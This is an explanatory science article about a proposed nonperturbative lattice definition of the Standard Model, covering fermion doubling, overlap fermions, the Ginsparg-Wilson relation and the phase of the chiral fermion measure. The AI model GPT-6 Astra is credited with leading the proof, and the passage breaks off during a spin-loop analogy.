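# GPT-6 Astra and a candidate lattice definition of the Standard Model

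## What was announced, and why the Standard Model lacked a full definition

The Standard Model describes the known elementary particles and three of the four fundamental forces (strong, weak and electromagnetic). Physicists have tested it for half a century, mostly with methods that treat the interactions between particles as small corrections to free motion. They lacked a nonperturbative definition, meaning one that doesn't assume the interactions are small. On 6 October 2026 the physicist Nathaniel Craig proposed one in a preprint, *A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions*.

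Craig heads the particle theorists at the University of California, Santa Barbara. He is also a visiting scientist at OpenAI, whose model GPT-6 Astra led the detailed proof. On 15 November OpenAI published his account of the work, *A step toward defining the Standard Model on a lattice*. It was the first guest post on a science blog that the company opened the same day with *Our new blog for science*. The blog is meant for researchers to describe what they are discovering with AI and how.

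Craig found a rule for putting the Standard Model's fermions (the particles of matter) on a grid of spacetime points so that the theory's gauge symmetry holds exactly, even when the grid is coarse. The rule does not require the forces to be weak.

The theorem in the preprint covers only one ingredient of the candidate definition, the fermion measure. This is the rule for integrating over the allowed fermion states, and it includes a phase that must be chosen for every configuration of the force fields. Craig proved that a measure with the required properties exists whenever the force field is smooth enough on the scale of a single grid square. The measure varies smoothly with the field and respects gauge symmetry, and distant parts of the field affect its local behavior only by exponentially small amounts. The smoothness threshold is the same for every lattice size. The theorem leaves one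 constant phase free for each disconnected piece of the space of allowed fields.

He proved this first for a larger symmetry group, SU(5), into which the Standard Model's forces fit, and then restricted the result to the Standard Model itself. The restricted result covers any number of generations of fermions (nature has three) and all four versions of the gauge group, which have the same forces and differ only in their global structure.

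Craig's abstract offers "a candidate nonperturbative lattice definition of the Standard Model". The word "candidate" reflects physical questions that the theorem does not settle. He has not shown that the lattice theory has reflection positivity, a property that guarantees an ordinary quantum-mechanical space of states. The leftover constant phases still need to be fixed on physical grounds, and the theory in continuous spacetime is a further problem. In the blog post, as quoted in Newsroom America's *Physicist Proposes Candidate Lattice Definition of the Standard Model* (2026), he called the construction "much more a beginning than an end" and left experts to discuss whether it has all the properties one would want.

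The first prominent outside reaction came from Edward Witten, a mathematical physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. He wrote in *A Note On Lattice Definition of Gauge Theories With Chiral Fermions* (2026) that Craig had overcome the difficulties that stopped earlier attempts, generally enough to include the Standard Model. Witten then reached a similar goal by a different method that shares one of Craig's main ingredients. This is good evidence that the goal is reachable, but weaker evidence for any particular estimate in Craig's proof.

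### What small corrections cannot reach

The fermions of the Standard Model are the quarks, which feel the strong force, and the leptons, such as the electron and the neutrinos, which do not. Each force acts through a gauge field. A quark, for example, carries a "color" charge, described by a list of three complex numbers. These numbers depend on a choice of axes, which is arbitrary at every point of spacetime. The gauge field relates the axes at each point to those at neighboring points. Changing the axes independently at every point is called a gauge transformation. It changes only the description, so it must leave every measurable quantity the same.

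Perturbation theory starts from particles that do not interact and adds the effects of the interaction in powers of its strength. For electromagnetism the expansion parameter is about 1/137, and the first few terms give very accurate predictions. But the series does not in general converge, so even knowing every term would not define the theory. For the strong force at the size of a proton, the parameter is of order one, which makes even the first terms useless. The standard example of a quantity that cannot be calculated this way is the proton's mass. Only about one per cent of it comes from the masses of the proton's three quarks, and nearly all the rest comes from the motion and interactions of the quarks and gluons (the particles of the strong force) inside.

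Quantum theory has a formula, the path integral, that does not assume interactions are small. It adds up contributions from every possible configuration of the fields, each weighted by a factor that depends on a quantity called the action, $S$. In ordinary time the factor is an oscillating phase. Physicists usually replace time with an imaginary variable, so that it behaves like a fourth direction of space ("Euclidean" spacetime). The factor then becomes $e^{-S}$, which strongly suppresses fields with large action. But a field has one or more values at every point, and an integral over infinitely many values has no obvious meaning.

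### Gauge fields on a grid

Lattice gauge theory, which Kenneth Wilson introduced in 1974, gives the integral a meaning by replacing Euclidean spacetime with a finite grid. Fermions sit on the sites. The gauge field sits on the edges, in the form of link variables: the matrix $U(x,\mu)$ carries a color vector from the site one step along direction $\mu$ back to the site $x$. A gauge transformation picks a matrix $g(x)$ at every site independently and changes each link at both of its ends,

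$$U(x,\mu)\;\to\; g(x)\,U(x,\mu)\,g(x+\hat\mu)^{-1},$$

where $x+\hat\mu$ is the neighboring site. The value of a single link therefore means little, since a change of axes can turn it into any other matrix in the group. To find something physical one multiplies the links around an elementary square. Call the corners of the square $x$, $y$, $z$ and $w$ in order, and write $U_{xy}$ for the matrix that carries a color vector from $y$ to $x$, so that $U_{yx}$ is its inverse. The product is the plaquette,

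$$U(p)=U_{xy}\,U_{yz}\,U_{zw}\,U_{wx}.$$

Under a gauge transformation, the factors of $g$ at the three other corners cancel in pairs, leaving $g(x)\,U(p)\,g(x)^{-1}$. The plaquette's trace and its distance from the identity matrix therefore do not change. For a smooth field on a grid of spacing $a$, that distance is roughly $a^2$ times the field strength, so a plaquette equal to the identity means there is no field through that square. Because Wilson built his action from plaquette traces, gauge symmetry is exact on the lattice however coarse the grid.

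This works very well for the strong force by itself, whose theory is quantum chromodynamics, or QCD. A lattice with 32 sites in each of the four directions has about 4.2 million links, each with eight adjustable parameters, so the integral runs over some 34 million variables. Because the number of variables is finite and the link matrices range over a compact group, the integral does not diverge. In the usual applications the weight is also positive, so a computer can treat it as a probability and sample typical fields at random. Such calculations have produced the proton's mass from first principles. MIT Physics (2021) reported that some lattice results on the proton's structure matched or beat the best measurements.

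Craig's theorem adds a restriction that ordinary lattice QCD does not need. Every plaquette must satisfy

$$\lVert 1-U(p)\rVert<\varepsilon$$

for a fixed small number $\varepsilon$, and a gauge field that passes is called admissible. The condition leaves individual links free to be far from the identity. Martin Lüscher, who introduced the idea decades ago, wanted to give a lattice field a definite topology. A continuum gauge field can contain a kind of knot, an instanton, and on an unrestricted lattice the knot can shrink until it slips between the sites and vanishes. Small plaquettes prevent that.

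Witten gives a reason to expect that discarding all the inadmissible fields does no harm. A typical plaquette differs from the identity by about the strength of the coupling at the lattice scale. For the strong and weak forces, asymptotic freedom makes that coupling shrink as the grid gets finer, until nearly every field that matters is admissible. The argument does not apply as it stands to the remaining part of the Standard Model, the U(1) of hypercharge, because its coupling slowly grows at short distances.

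A theory on a grid of fixed spacing also differs from a theory in continuous spacetime. The grid theory is a finite integral that can be written down completely, and Craig's result is of this kind. Getting a continuum theory requires making the grid ever finer while holding physical quantities fixed, and showing that the answers converge to those of a sensible quantum theory. OpenAI announced separate work on this second problem on 26 October, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, under the heading of QCD and "completions of the Standard Model". According to Newsroom America, Craig regards OpenAI's proof of the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which describes gauge fields without matter, as the missing piece for a continuum definition. A committee of physicists, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), checked the proof and reported on 25 November, in *Proof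 by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, that it had passed stronger tests than the one OpenAI first offered. They released the remaining material unassessed. Yang–Mills theory does not include fermions like those of the Standard Model, which had always been the source of difficulty on the lattice.

### Left-handed particles

A massless fermion is left-handed if its spin points against its direction of motion and right-handed if it points along it. Fermions with mass are less simple, but their fields still split into a left-handed and a right-handed part. The strong force acts on both parts of a quark in the same way. But the W particles of the weak force, which turn electrons into neutrinos and one kind of quark into another, couple only to left-handed fermions and right-handed antifermions. The two parts also have different values of hypercharge. Physicists call a gauge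 theory that treats the two parts differently "chiral", from the Greek for hand, and one that treats them alike, such as QCD, "vector-like".

The difference appears in the fermion part of the path integral. For a given gauge field, integrating over the left-handed fermions gives a complex number, the determinant of an operator that describes how they move through that field. In QCD the right-handed partners carry the same charges and contribute the complex conjugate, so the phases cancel and the product is positive. A chiral theory has no such partners to cancel the phase. Witten points out that any of the standard methods will define the size of the determinant, and that only its phase is subtle.

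If a gauge transformation changes that phase, the theory has a gauge anomaly. Two descriptions of one and the same field then enter the integral with different weights, and the result depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. This is fatal to the theory, and no cleverness with grids can repair it. Whether it happens depends on the list of fermions. For hypercharge the test is that the cubes of the charges, summed over all left-handed states, must come to zero. It is convenient to describe each right-handed particle by its left-handed antiparticle, and to multiply the charges by six to get whole numbers. One generation then looks like this:

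| Left-handed fermion | States | Hypercharge × 6 | States × cube |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Quark pair (up and down) | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Up antiquark | 3 | −4 | −192 |
| Down antiquark | 3 | 2 | 24 |
| Lepton pair (neutrino and electron) | 2 | −3 | −54 |
| Positron | 1 | 6 | 216 |
| Total | 15 | | 0 |

The quarks contribute −162 and the leptons +162, so with these charges neither group would be consistent alone. Similar sums involving the strong and weak charges are also zero, as is the plain sum of the hypercharges, which must be zero for the theory to be consistent with gravity.

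These sums detect local anomalies, which a small change of the field reveals. Global anomalies show up only when one carries the field around a closed loop of configurations and the phase does not return to its starting value. The best-known example rules out an SU(2) theory with an odd number of left-handed pairs. A generation of the Standard Model has four, three of quarks (one per color) and one of leptons. Witten uses a quicker argument to exclude every global anomaly at once. The fifteen states in the table fit exactly into two multiplets of SU(5), one of ten states and one of five, and this set of fermions passes the known tests, which are complete for a group like SU(5).

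The continuum theory therefore had no known inconsistency, but two problems stood in the way of a lattice version. First, a lattice fermion in its simplest form has unwanted partners of the opposite handedness, which undo the chirality. Overlap fermions, due to Rajamani Narayanan and Herbert Neuberger, solved that problem in the 1990s, but they leave the phase of the fermion measure open. Second, the cancellation in the table is not enough on a lattice. Craig notes that at nonzero lattice spacing a remnant of the anomaly can survive at each site even when the continuum anomaly vanishes. The phase of the measure has to remove that remnant exactly, for every admissible field, without depending on distant parts of the lattice. Lüscher did this for theories with electromagnetism-like U(1) charges. For groups like those of the strong and weak forces he could do it only order by order in perturbation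 theory, and for the full Standard Model the choice of phase stayed open for more than 25 years.

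## How overlap fermions avoid unwanted partner particles

A free massless fermion moves according to the Dirac operator, $\gamma_\mu\partial_\mu$, summed over the four directions of Euclidean spacetime. The four matrices $\gamma_\mu$ each square to one, and any two of them anticommute, so $\gamma_1\gamma_2=-\gamma_2\gamma_1$, for example. Their product, $\gamma_5=\gamma_1\gamma_2\gamma_3\gamma_4$, also squares to one and anticommutes with all four. A field is left-handed if $\gamma_5\psi=-\psi$ and right-handed if $\gamma_5\psi=\psi$. Because the Dirac operator anticommutes with $\gamma_5$, the left- and right-handed parts of a massless fermion move independently.

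The operator acts on a wave $e^{ipx}$ as the matrix $i\gamma_\mu p_\mu$, which vanishes only at $p=0$. Its inverse, the propagator, gives the amplitude for the fermion to travel from one point to another. Each zero of the operator is a pole of the propagator, and each pole describes one species of massless particle, so the number of massless species on a lattice equals the number of zeros of the lattice operator.

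### Sixteen particles instead of one

On a grid of spacing $a$, a difference has to replace the derivative. The natural choice is the symmetric difference, $[\psi(x+a)-\psi(x-a)]/2a$, which multiplies the wave $e^{ipx}$ by $i\sin(ap)/a$. For small $p$ this is close to $ip$, the factor the derivative gives. But the sine vanishes at $p=\pi/a$ as well as at $p=0$. The wave with $p=\pi/a$ is the shortest that fits on the grid, and it takes the values $+1,-1,+1,-1$ on successive sites. The two neighbors of any site have equal values, so the symmetric difference is zero even though the wave changes as fast as the grid allows.

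In four dimensions the naive operator is

$$D_{\text{naive}}(p)=\frac{i}{a}\sum_{\mu=1}^{4}\gamma_\mu\sin(ap_\mu),$$

and it vanishes whenever each of the four components is either $0$ or $\pi/a$. That makes $2^4=16$ zeros, so a single lattice fermion describes sixteen particles. This is fermion doubling, and the fifteen extra species are the doublers.

The doublers' handedness ruins a chiral theory. Near $p_1=\pi/a$ the sine has the opposite slope, so the particle there behaves like an ordinary fermion with $-\gamma_1$ in place of $\gamma_1$. Each such sign change also reverses the sign of $\gamma_5$, the product of the four matrices. A doubler with an odd number of momentum components at $\pi/a$ therefore has the opposite handedness to the original particle. There are $4+4=8$ of these, and $1+6+1=8$ species with the original handedness, including the original particle. Putting only a left-handed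 field on the grid therefore still produces eight left-handed and eight right-handed particles, all with the same charges.

A better difference formula does not help. In one dimension a graph is enough to see why. Replace $\sin(ap)/a$ by any continuous real function that repeats with period $2\pi/a$. If it rises through zero at $p=0$, it must fall through zero again before the period ends, and the falling zero is a doubler. Holger Nielsen and Masao Ninomiya proved in 1981 that four dimensions offer no way out either. Lüscher, in *Exact chiral symmetry on the lattice and the Ginsparg-Wilson relation*, stated a simple version of their theorem for a free fermion whose operator $D$ is the same everywhere on the lattice. Four properties cannot all hold at once:

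1. $D(p)$ is a periodic, analytic function of the momentum.
2. At small momenta $D(p)$ equals $i\gamma_\mu p_\mu$, up to corrections of order $ap^2$.
3. $D(p)$ is invertible at every other momentum.
4. $D$ anticommutes with $\gamma_5$.

The first property keeps the operator local, meaning that the coupling between distant sites is exponentially small. The second and third together ensure that the operator describes the right particle and no others, and the fourth is ordinary chiral symmetry. The naive operator lacks only the third. Using $i\gamma_\mu p_\mu$ itself up to the largest momentum gives up the first instead. The function then jumps at the end of each period, and the coupling between sites falls off only as the inverse of their distance.

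### Wilson's remedy and its cost

Wilson gave up the fourth property. He added a term that vanishes at $p=0$ but is large at the doublers:

$$D_W(p)=\frac{i}{a}\sum_{\mu}\gamma_\mu\sin(ap_\mu)+\frac{1}{a}\sum_{\mu}\bigl[1-\cos(ap_\mu)\bigr].$$

At a momentum with $k$ components equal to $\pi/a$ and the rest equal to zero, all the sines are zero and each of the $k$ components adds 2 to the second sum, so $aD_W=2k$. The extra term acts as a mass, giving the doublers masses between $2/a$ and $8/a$. These masses grow without limit as the grid becomes finer, and only the particle at $k=0$ remains massless.

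Like any mass term, the new term connects the left-handed part of the fermion to the right-handed part. Hernández, Jansen and Lüscher list the main complications for QCD in *Locality properties of Neuberger's lattice Dirac operator*: nothing protects the quark masses from unwanted shifts, and the leading lattice errors are proportional to $a$ instead of $a^2$. The problem is much worse for the weak force, because the two parts have different charges and a term that connects them breaks gauge symmetry.

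Discarding the right-handed part does not work either. The matrices $P_\pm=\tfrac12(1\pm\gamma_5)$ project onto the part of a field with one handedness. Lüscher's *Chiral gauge theories revisited* shows that using them to keep only the left-handed part of Wilson's fermion reduces the operator to $P_+D_WP_-$. Wilson's term drops out because $P_+P_-=0$, and all the doublers return. Before the 1990s, as DeGrand (2025) describes in *The Ginsparg-Wilson relation and overlap fermions*, the choice was between chiral fermions with doublers and fermions without doublers that violate chiral symmetry.

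### The overlap operator

Narayanan and Neuberger's solution uses Wilson's operator as an ingredient. In the form that Neuberger later gave it, one first builds the Hermitian Wilson operator,

$$H=\gamma_5\,(aD_W-1).$$

$H$ is Hermitian because $\gamma_5D_W\gamma_5$ is the adjoint of $D_W$, so its eigenvalues are real. Next comes its sign, $\operatorname{sign}H=H/\sqrt{H^2}$, which has the same eigenvectors but has $+1$ in place of every positive eigenvalue and $-1$ in place of every negative one. The overlap operator is then

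$$D=\frac{1}{a}\,\bigl(1+\gamma_5\operatorname{sign}H\bigr).$$

At the sixteen momenta where the naive operator vanishes, $H$ is simply $\gamma_5(2k-1)$, and the rest is arithmetic:

| Components equal to $\pi/a$ ($k$) | Number of momenta | $aD_W$ | $H$ | $\operatorname{sign}H$ | $aD$ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | $-\gamma_5$ | $-\gamma_5$ | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | $\gamma_5$ | $\gamma_5$ | 2 |
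| 2 | 6 | 4 | $3\gamma_5$ | $\gamma_5$ | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | $5\gamma_5$ | $\gamma_5$ | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 8 | $7\gamma_5$ | $\gamma_5$ | 2 |

The physical particle stays massless, while every doubler has $D=2/a$. This result depends only on whether each of Wilson's masses is above or below the subtracted 1, so any number between 0 and 2 would work as well. Subtracting 3 would make the four species with $k=1$ massless too. Adding a positive number instead of subtracting one would leave no massless particle. Neuberger warns about this last case in *More about exactly massless quarks on the lattice*.

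The table covers only sixteen momenta, and the sign would be undefined wherever $H$ had a zero eigenvalue. In the free theory this never happens. Squaring $H$ gives

$$H(p)^2=1+2\sum_{\mu<\nu}\bigl[1-\cos(ap_\mu)\bigr]\bigl[1-\cos(ap_\nu)\bigr],$$

and since no factor in the sum is negative, $H^2\ge1$ at every momentum. Lu and Shao (2026), in *On reflection positivity of lattice chiral fermions*, use this formula to write $D(p)$ in closed form. It vanishes only at $p=0$, where it reduces to the continuum Dirac operator. It is also analytic, so the overlap operator has the first three properties on Lüscher's list.

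The formula for $D$ comes from a five-dimensional picture, in which a fermion of mass $M$ is confined to one side of a four-dimensional wall, at distances $s\ge0$ from it. For a mode that is massless along the wall, the equation in the fifth direction is $\gamma_5\,\partial_su=Mu$. Its left-handed solution falls off as $e^{-Ms}$, so it stays near the wall. The right-handed solution grows as $e^{Ms}$ and is not an allowed state. At low energies, an observer would find a single left-handed particle in four dimensions. David Kaplan noticed in 1992 that this still works when the five-dimensional space is a lattice, and Lüscher's lectures derive the overlap operator as the one that governs motion along the wall. The name comes from Narayanan and Neuberger, who had written the fermion determinant as the overlap between the ground states of two systems of many fermions. In 1997, Neuberger's *Exactly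 massless quarks on the lattice* gave the explicit formula by reducing that overlap to the determinant of an ordinary finite matrix.

### A modified chiral symmetry

The overlap operator does not anticommute with $\gamma_5$. What it satisfies instead follows from the fact that a sign squares to one. Write $s=\operatorname{sign}H$, so that $aD=1+\gamma_5s$. Then

$$aD\,\gamma_5\,aD=(1+\gamma_5s)\,\gamma_5\,(1+\gamma_5s)=\gamma_5+s+\gamma_5s\gamma_5+\gamma_5s^2 .$$

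With $s^2=1$ the right-hand side is $2\gamma_5+s+\gamma_5s\gamma_5$, which is also what one gets by adding $\gamma_5\,aD$ and $aD\,\gamma_5$. Dividing by $a$ gives the Ginsparg–Wilson relation,

$$\gamma_5D+D\gamma_5=a\,D\gamma_5D .$$

Paul Ginsparg and Wilson had published this equation in 1982. They found it by averaging a chirally symmetric continuum theory over small blocks of spacetime, and regarded it as a remnant of the lost symmetry. Sixteen years later Neuberger showed that his operator satisfies it, and called the observation "rather trivial". Multiplying the relation by the propagator $D^{-1}$ from both sides shows how little is missing:

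$$\gamma_5D^{-1}+D^{-1}\gamma_5=a\gamma_5 .$$

The right-hand side connects each site only to itself. Between any two different sites the propagator respects ordinary chiral symmetry exactly.

In the same year Lüscher found that the relation implies much more than a remnant. In the version that Craig uses, one defines a modified chirality matrix,

$$\hat\gamma_5=\gamma_5(1-aD)=-\operatorname{sign}H .$$

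It is Hermitian and squares to one, just like $\gamma_5$, and the Ginsparg–Wilson relation becomes $D\hat\gamma_5=-\gamma_5D$. Now rotate the fermion field $\psi$ with $\hat\gamma_5$ and the antifermion field $\bar\psi$ with the ordinary $\gamma_5$, by the same small angle $\alpha$. The fermion action, the sum of $\bar\psi D\psi$ over all sites, changes by

$$i\alpha\,\bar\psi\,(\gamma_5D+D\hat\gamma_5)\,\psi=0 .$$

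The symmetry is exact at any lattice spacing. The transformation can use different matrices for the two fields because $\psi$ and $\bar\psi$ are independent integration variables in the Euclidean path integral.

An exact symmetry makes it possible to separate left from right consistently. The chiral projectors are

$$\hat P_-=\tfrac12(1-\hat\gamma_5)=\tfrac12(1+\operatorname{sign}H),\qquad P_+=\tfrac12(1+\gamma_5),$$

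and a left-handed lattice fermion has to satisfy $\hat P_-\psi=\psi$ and $\bar\psi P_+=\bar\psi$. In words, the allowed fermion states are those built from the positive eigenvalues of $H$. Since $D\hat P_-=P_+D$, the action splits cleanly into a left-handed and a right-handed part, and this time discarding the right-handed part does not bring the doublers back.

The overlap operator is consistent with the Nielsen–Ninomiya theorem because it gives up the fourth property and satisfies the Ginsparg–Wilson relation instead. Lüscher says in his lectures that the theorem is often inaccurately quoted as forbidding a single left-handed fermion on a four-dimensional lattice. With the overlap operator, the meaning of "left-handed" changes at short wavelengths. The product $aD$ is tiny at momenta far below $1/a$, so $\hat\gamma_5$ is practically the same as $\gamma_5$. At the doubler momenta, $aD=2$,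 so $\hat\gamma_5=-\gamma_5$ and the left- and right-handed labels are swapped. In between, the allowed states have to turn from one handedness to the other, and this twist matters for whether the lattice theory has a Hilbert space.

The best evidence that this redefined symmetry is the right one comes from QCD with massless quarks. In the continuum, the chiral rotation that turns all quark flavors alike is not a symmetry of the quantum theory, so a lattice theory in which it was an exact symmetry would be wrong. Lüscher showed that his redefined rotation leaves the action unchanged but changes the integration measure by an amount proportional to the trace of $\hat\gamma_5$. That trace is twice the difference between the numbers of right-handed and left-handed zero modes of $D$, which is the continuum result. Rotations that treat the flavors differently and have zero trace over them remain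 exact symmetries, as in the continuum.

### Switching on the gauge field

Everything so far concerned a free fermion. To add a gauge field, one replaces each step from site to site by a step that also applies the link variable:

$$(T_\mu\psi)(x)=U(x,\mu)\,\psi(x+\hat\mu).$$

Wilson's operator consists of these steps, their inverses and the $\gamma$ matrices, so $D_W$, $H$, $\operatorname{sign}H$ and $D$ all depend on the gauge field. The Ginsparg–Wilson relation still holds, because its derivation used only $s^2=1$. The proof of the bound $H^2\ge1$ no longer applies, because it used plane waves, which work only if a step in direction 1 followed by a step in direction 2 has the same effect as the two steps in the opposite order. With a gauge field, the two routes around a square differ by its plaquette.

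Neuberger, in *Bounds on the Wilson Dirac Operator*, turned this into an estimate. The size of the commutator $T_\mu T_\nu-T_\nu T_\mu$ equals the largest value of $\lVert1-U(p)\rVert$ among the plaquettes in that plane. He then wrote $H^2$ as 1, plus an operator that cannot be negative, plus terms that contain only commutators. If every plaquette satisfies $\lVert1-U(p)\rVert\le\varepsilon$, the six planes of a four-dimensional lattice together give

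$$H^2\;\ge\;1-6\,(2+\sqrt2)\,\varepsilon\;\approx\;1-20.5\,\varepsilon .$$

Hernández and colleagues had earlier obtained the same kind of bound with 30 in place of 20.5. For $\varepsilon$ below about 0.049, Neuberger's version keeps every eigenvalue of $H$ at least a fixed distance from zero on a lattice of any size, so the admissibility condition serves this second purpose too. The plaquette matrices $U(p)$ in the formula are the ones that act on the fermions. Craig notes that for his fifteen SU(5) fermions $\lVert1-U(p)\rVert$ can be up to twice as large as for the basic five-component color vector, so his threshold must be correspondingly smaller.

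Without some restriction on the gauge fields, $H$ must have a zero eigenvalue for some of them. Neuberger's argument uses the topological charge, a whole number that the overlap operator assigns to every lattice gauge field and that differs between some fields. One can continuously deform any set of link variables into any other, so the charge must jump somewhere between two fields with different charges. The jump occurs where an eigenvalue of $H$ passes through zero, which makes $\operatorname{sign}H$, and therefore $D$, change abruptly. Admissibility excludes the fields where $H$ has a zero eigenvalue. The remaining fields form disconnected pieces, and $D$ varies smoothly with the link variables within each piece.

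The gap in $H$ also makes the overlap operator local, up to exponentially small tails. $D_W$ connects only neighboring sites, but the inverse square root in $\operatorname{sign}H$ connects every site to every other. Hernández and colleagues expanded this inverse square root in polynomials of $H^2$. A polynomial of degree $n$ reaches at most $2n$ steps across the lattice, and the terms shrink exponentially with $n$ if the eigenvalues of $H^2$ lie between two fixed positive numbers. The upper bound always holds, because by Neuberger's estimate the eigenvalues of $H$ never exceed 7 in absolute value for any gauge field. Admissibility guarantees the lower bound.

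These bounds are conservative. Hernández and colleagues also measured how the operator decays with distance on simulated QCD fields, leaving out the effect of the quarks on the gauge field. The plaquettes were too far from the identity for the theorem to apply, yet the operator remained local. On their finest lattices it fell off as $e^{-0.40\,r/a}$ with distance $r$, whereas the general estimate, using the measured eigenvalues, guaranteed only $e^{-0.03\,r/a}$. On coarser lattices some eigenvalues of $H^2$ came very close to zero, but the operator stayed local because the corresponding eigenstates were confined to small regions. That may be enough for simulating QCD, but Craig's construction also needs $D$ to vary smoothly with the gauge field, and an eigenvalue of $H$ crossing zero would break that smoothness even if the operator remained local.

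A difficulty remains even on admissible fields because the projector $\hat P_-=\tfrac12(1+\operatorname{sign}H)$ contains the link variables, so the set of allowed fermion states depends on the gauge field. Lüscher's lectures describe this set as a plane inside the larger space of all lattice fermion fields, which tilts as the gauge field varies. The number of allowed states is constant within each connected piece of the space of admissible fields but can differ between pieces. Antifermions don't have this problem because $P_+$ contains only $\gamma_5$, so their allowed states do not depend on the gauge field.

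In QCD, the fermion integral covers left- and right-handed states together, and this space is the same for every gauge field. A chiral theory integrates over states of only one handedness, and the projector that selects them depends on the gauge field. Each gauge field therefore needs its own set of basis states, and the projector does not determine the overall phase of that set. Craig says overlap fermions appear to have moved the difficulty from chirality to gauge invariance.

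## The phase that overlap fermions leave undetermined

To integrate over a fermion field one needs coordinates for it. For a gauge field $U$, let $v_1(U),\dots,v_N(U)$ be an orthonormal basis of the allowed fermion states, so that $\hat P_-v_k=v_k$. Every left-handed field is a combination of these states,

$$\psi(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{N}v_k(x;U)\,c_k .$$

The coefficients $c_k$ are Grassmann variables. They anticommute ($c_1c_2=-c_2c_1$), which builds the exclusion principle into the path integral. The fermion measure is the product of their differentials, $dc_1\,dc_2\cdots dc_N$, times a similar product for the antifermions. The antifermion basis states $\bar v_l$ can be the same for every gauge field, so they add at most a constant phase. When $M$ is square, integrating $e^{-S}$ with this measure gives the determinant of the matrix

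$$M_{lk}=\sum_x\bar v_l(x)\,(Dv_k)(x).$$

Nothing singles out one basis of allowed states. The coefficients in a second orthonormal basis are $\tilde c=Qc$, where $Q$ is a unitary matrix. With ordinary variables this would multiply the product of differentials by $\det Q$. Grassmann variables do the opposite:

$$\prod_k d\tilde c_k=(\det Q)^{-1}\prod_k dc_k .$$

The determinant of a unitary matrix has absolute value 1, so the two measures differ by a phase. For example, multiplying $v_1$ by $e^{i\alpha}$ and leaving the other states unchanged multiplies both the measure and $\det M$ by $e^{i\alpha}$.

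Very little of the freedom in choosing a basis matters. On a lattice with 32 sites in each direction, one generation of fermions typically has about 31 million allowed states, and a choice of basis involves some $10^{15}$ real parameters. Only one combination of them, the phase of $\det Q$, affects the measure. Craig displays it as an explicit factor $e^{i\varphi_v(U)}$ in front of the differentials, so that the fermion integral is

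$$Z_F(U)=e^{i\varphi_v(U)}\det M(U).$$

A phase common to all gauge fields would cancel from every prediction, because an expectation value is a ratio of two path integrals. But the path integral sums the contributions of different gauge fields, and their relative phases determine whether those contributions reinforce or cancel each other.

### The measure term and the measure current

Instead of choosing $\varphi_v(U)$ directly, one can specify how the measure responds when the gauge field changes slightly. Lüscher, in *Weyl fermions on the lattice and the non-abelian gauge anomaly*, developed this approach for general gauge groups. With the lattice spacing set to 1, a small change $\eta$ of the gauge field multiplies every link by a matrix close to the identity,

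$$U(x,\mu)\;\to\;\bigl[1+\eta_\mu(x)\bigr]\,U(x,\mu).$$

Each $\eta_\mu(x)$ is a combination of the matrices $T^a$ that generate the gauge group (there are 24 of them for SU(5)), with small real coefficients $\eta^a_\mu(x)$. The symbol $\delta_\eta$ stands for the resulting first-order change in any quantity that depends on the gauge field. The measure term is

$$\mathfrak L_\eta=i\sum_k(v_k,\delta_\eta v_k)-\delta_\eta\varphi_v ,$$

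with $(v,w)$ the inner product of two lattice fields. The sum records how the phases of the basis states turn as the gauge field changes, and the last term is the change in the explicit phase. If one switches to another basis and adjusts $\varphi_v$ to keep the same measure, the two terms change by opposite amounts. $\mathfrak L_\eta$ therefore belongs to the measure and not to the basis.

The measure term is linear in the change of the links, so it has the form

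$$\mathfrak L_\eta=\sum_{x,\mu,a}\eta^a_\mu(x)\,j^a_\mu(x;U).$$

The coefficients $j^a_\mu$ are the measure current. For SU(5) it consists of 24 real numbers on every link, each of which can depend on the whole gauge field. Its effect on the fermion integral is

$$\delta_\eta\log Z_F=\mathrm{Tr}\{(\delta_\eta D)\,\hat P_-D^{-1}P_+\}-i\,\mathfrak L_\eta ,$$

wherever $D$ has an inverse. The trace is what one would expect from differentiating a determinant, and the measure term is there because the allowed states move.

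Gauge invariance is easy to arrange alone but hard to combine with locality. For example, one could preserve gauge invariance by choosing the phase that makes $Z_F$ positive for every gauge field, but this formula shows that locality would be lost. The measure term would have to cancel the imaginary part of the trace, which contains the propagator $D^{-1}$. For a massless particle, the propagator falls off only as a power of the distance, so the current on one link would depend strongly on links far away.

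### A spin carried around a loop

A single spin-1/2 particle in a magnetic field shows how choosing a phase consistently can be difficult. This example draws on an analogy between the measure term and the Berry connection, which describes the phase of a quantum state as its surroundings slowly change. Aoyama and Kikukawa (1999) mention the analogy in *A lattice implementation of the η-invariant and effective action for chiral fermions*.

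Let the field point along the unit vector $n$, and take $H=n\cdot\sigma$, where $\sigma$ stands for the three Pauli matrices. $H$ has eigenvalues $+1$ and $-1$. Keeping only the positive one gives the projector $\tfrac12(1+n\cdot\sigma)$, which has the same form as the chiral projector $\tfrac12(1+\operatorname{sign}H)$. The direction $n$ plays the part of the gauge field, and there is a single allowed state,

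$$v=\begin{pmatrix}\cos(\theta/2)\\ e^{i\phi}\sin(\theta/2)\end{pmatrix},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle from the north pole and $\phi$ the longitude.

Now carry the field direction once around a circle of constant $\theta$. The projector supplies a rule for transporting the state: at each step, change it as little as possible, so that the change has no component along the state itself. Relative to $v$, the transported state then turns by the angle $i(v,\partial_\phi v)=-\sin^2(\theta/2)$ per unit of longitude. Over the whole circle this adds up to

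$$-2\pi\sin^2(\theta/2)=-\tfrac12\,\Omega,\qquad \Omega=2\pi(1-\cos\theta),$$

where $\Omega$ is the solid angle that the circle encloses. The return phase is therefore $e^{-i\Omega/2}$. A loop around the equator has $\Omega=2\pi$, and the state comes back with the opposite sign. The same formula holds for loops of any shape.

No measure term that is smooth over the whole sphere can reproduce this phase around every loop. If one did, its integral around a circle of latitude would equal $-\Omega/2$, up to a multiple of $2\pi$. Both quantities approach zero as the circle shrinks to the north pole, and both change continuously as the circle moves south, so the multiple of $2\pi$ is always zero. The integral would therefore approach $-2\pi$ as the circle shrinks to the south pole, but the integral of a smooth term around a shrinking circle must approach zero. The formula for $v$ is not smooth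 at the south pole, where the state becomes $(0,e^{i\phi})$ and still depends on the longitude even though all longitudes meet there.

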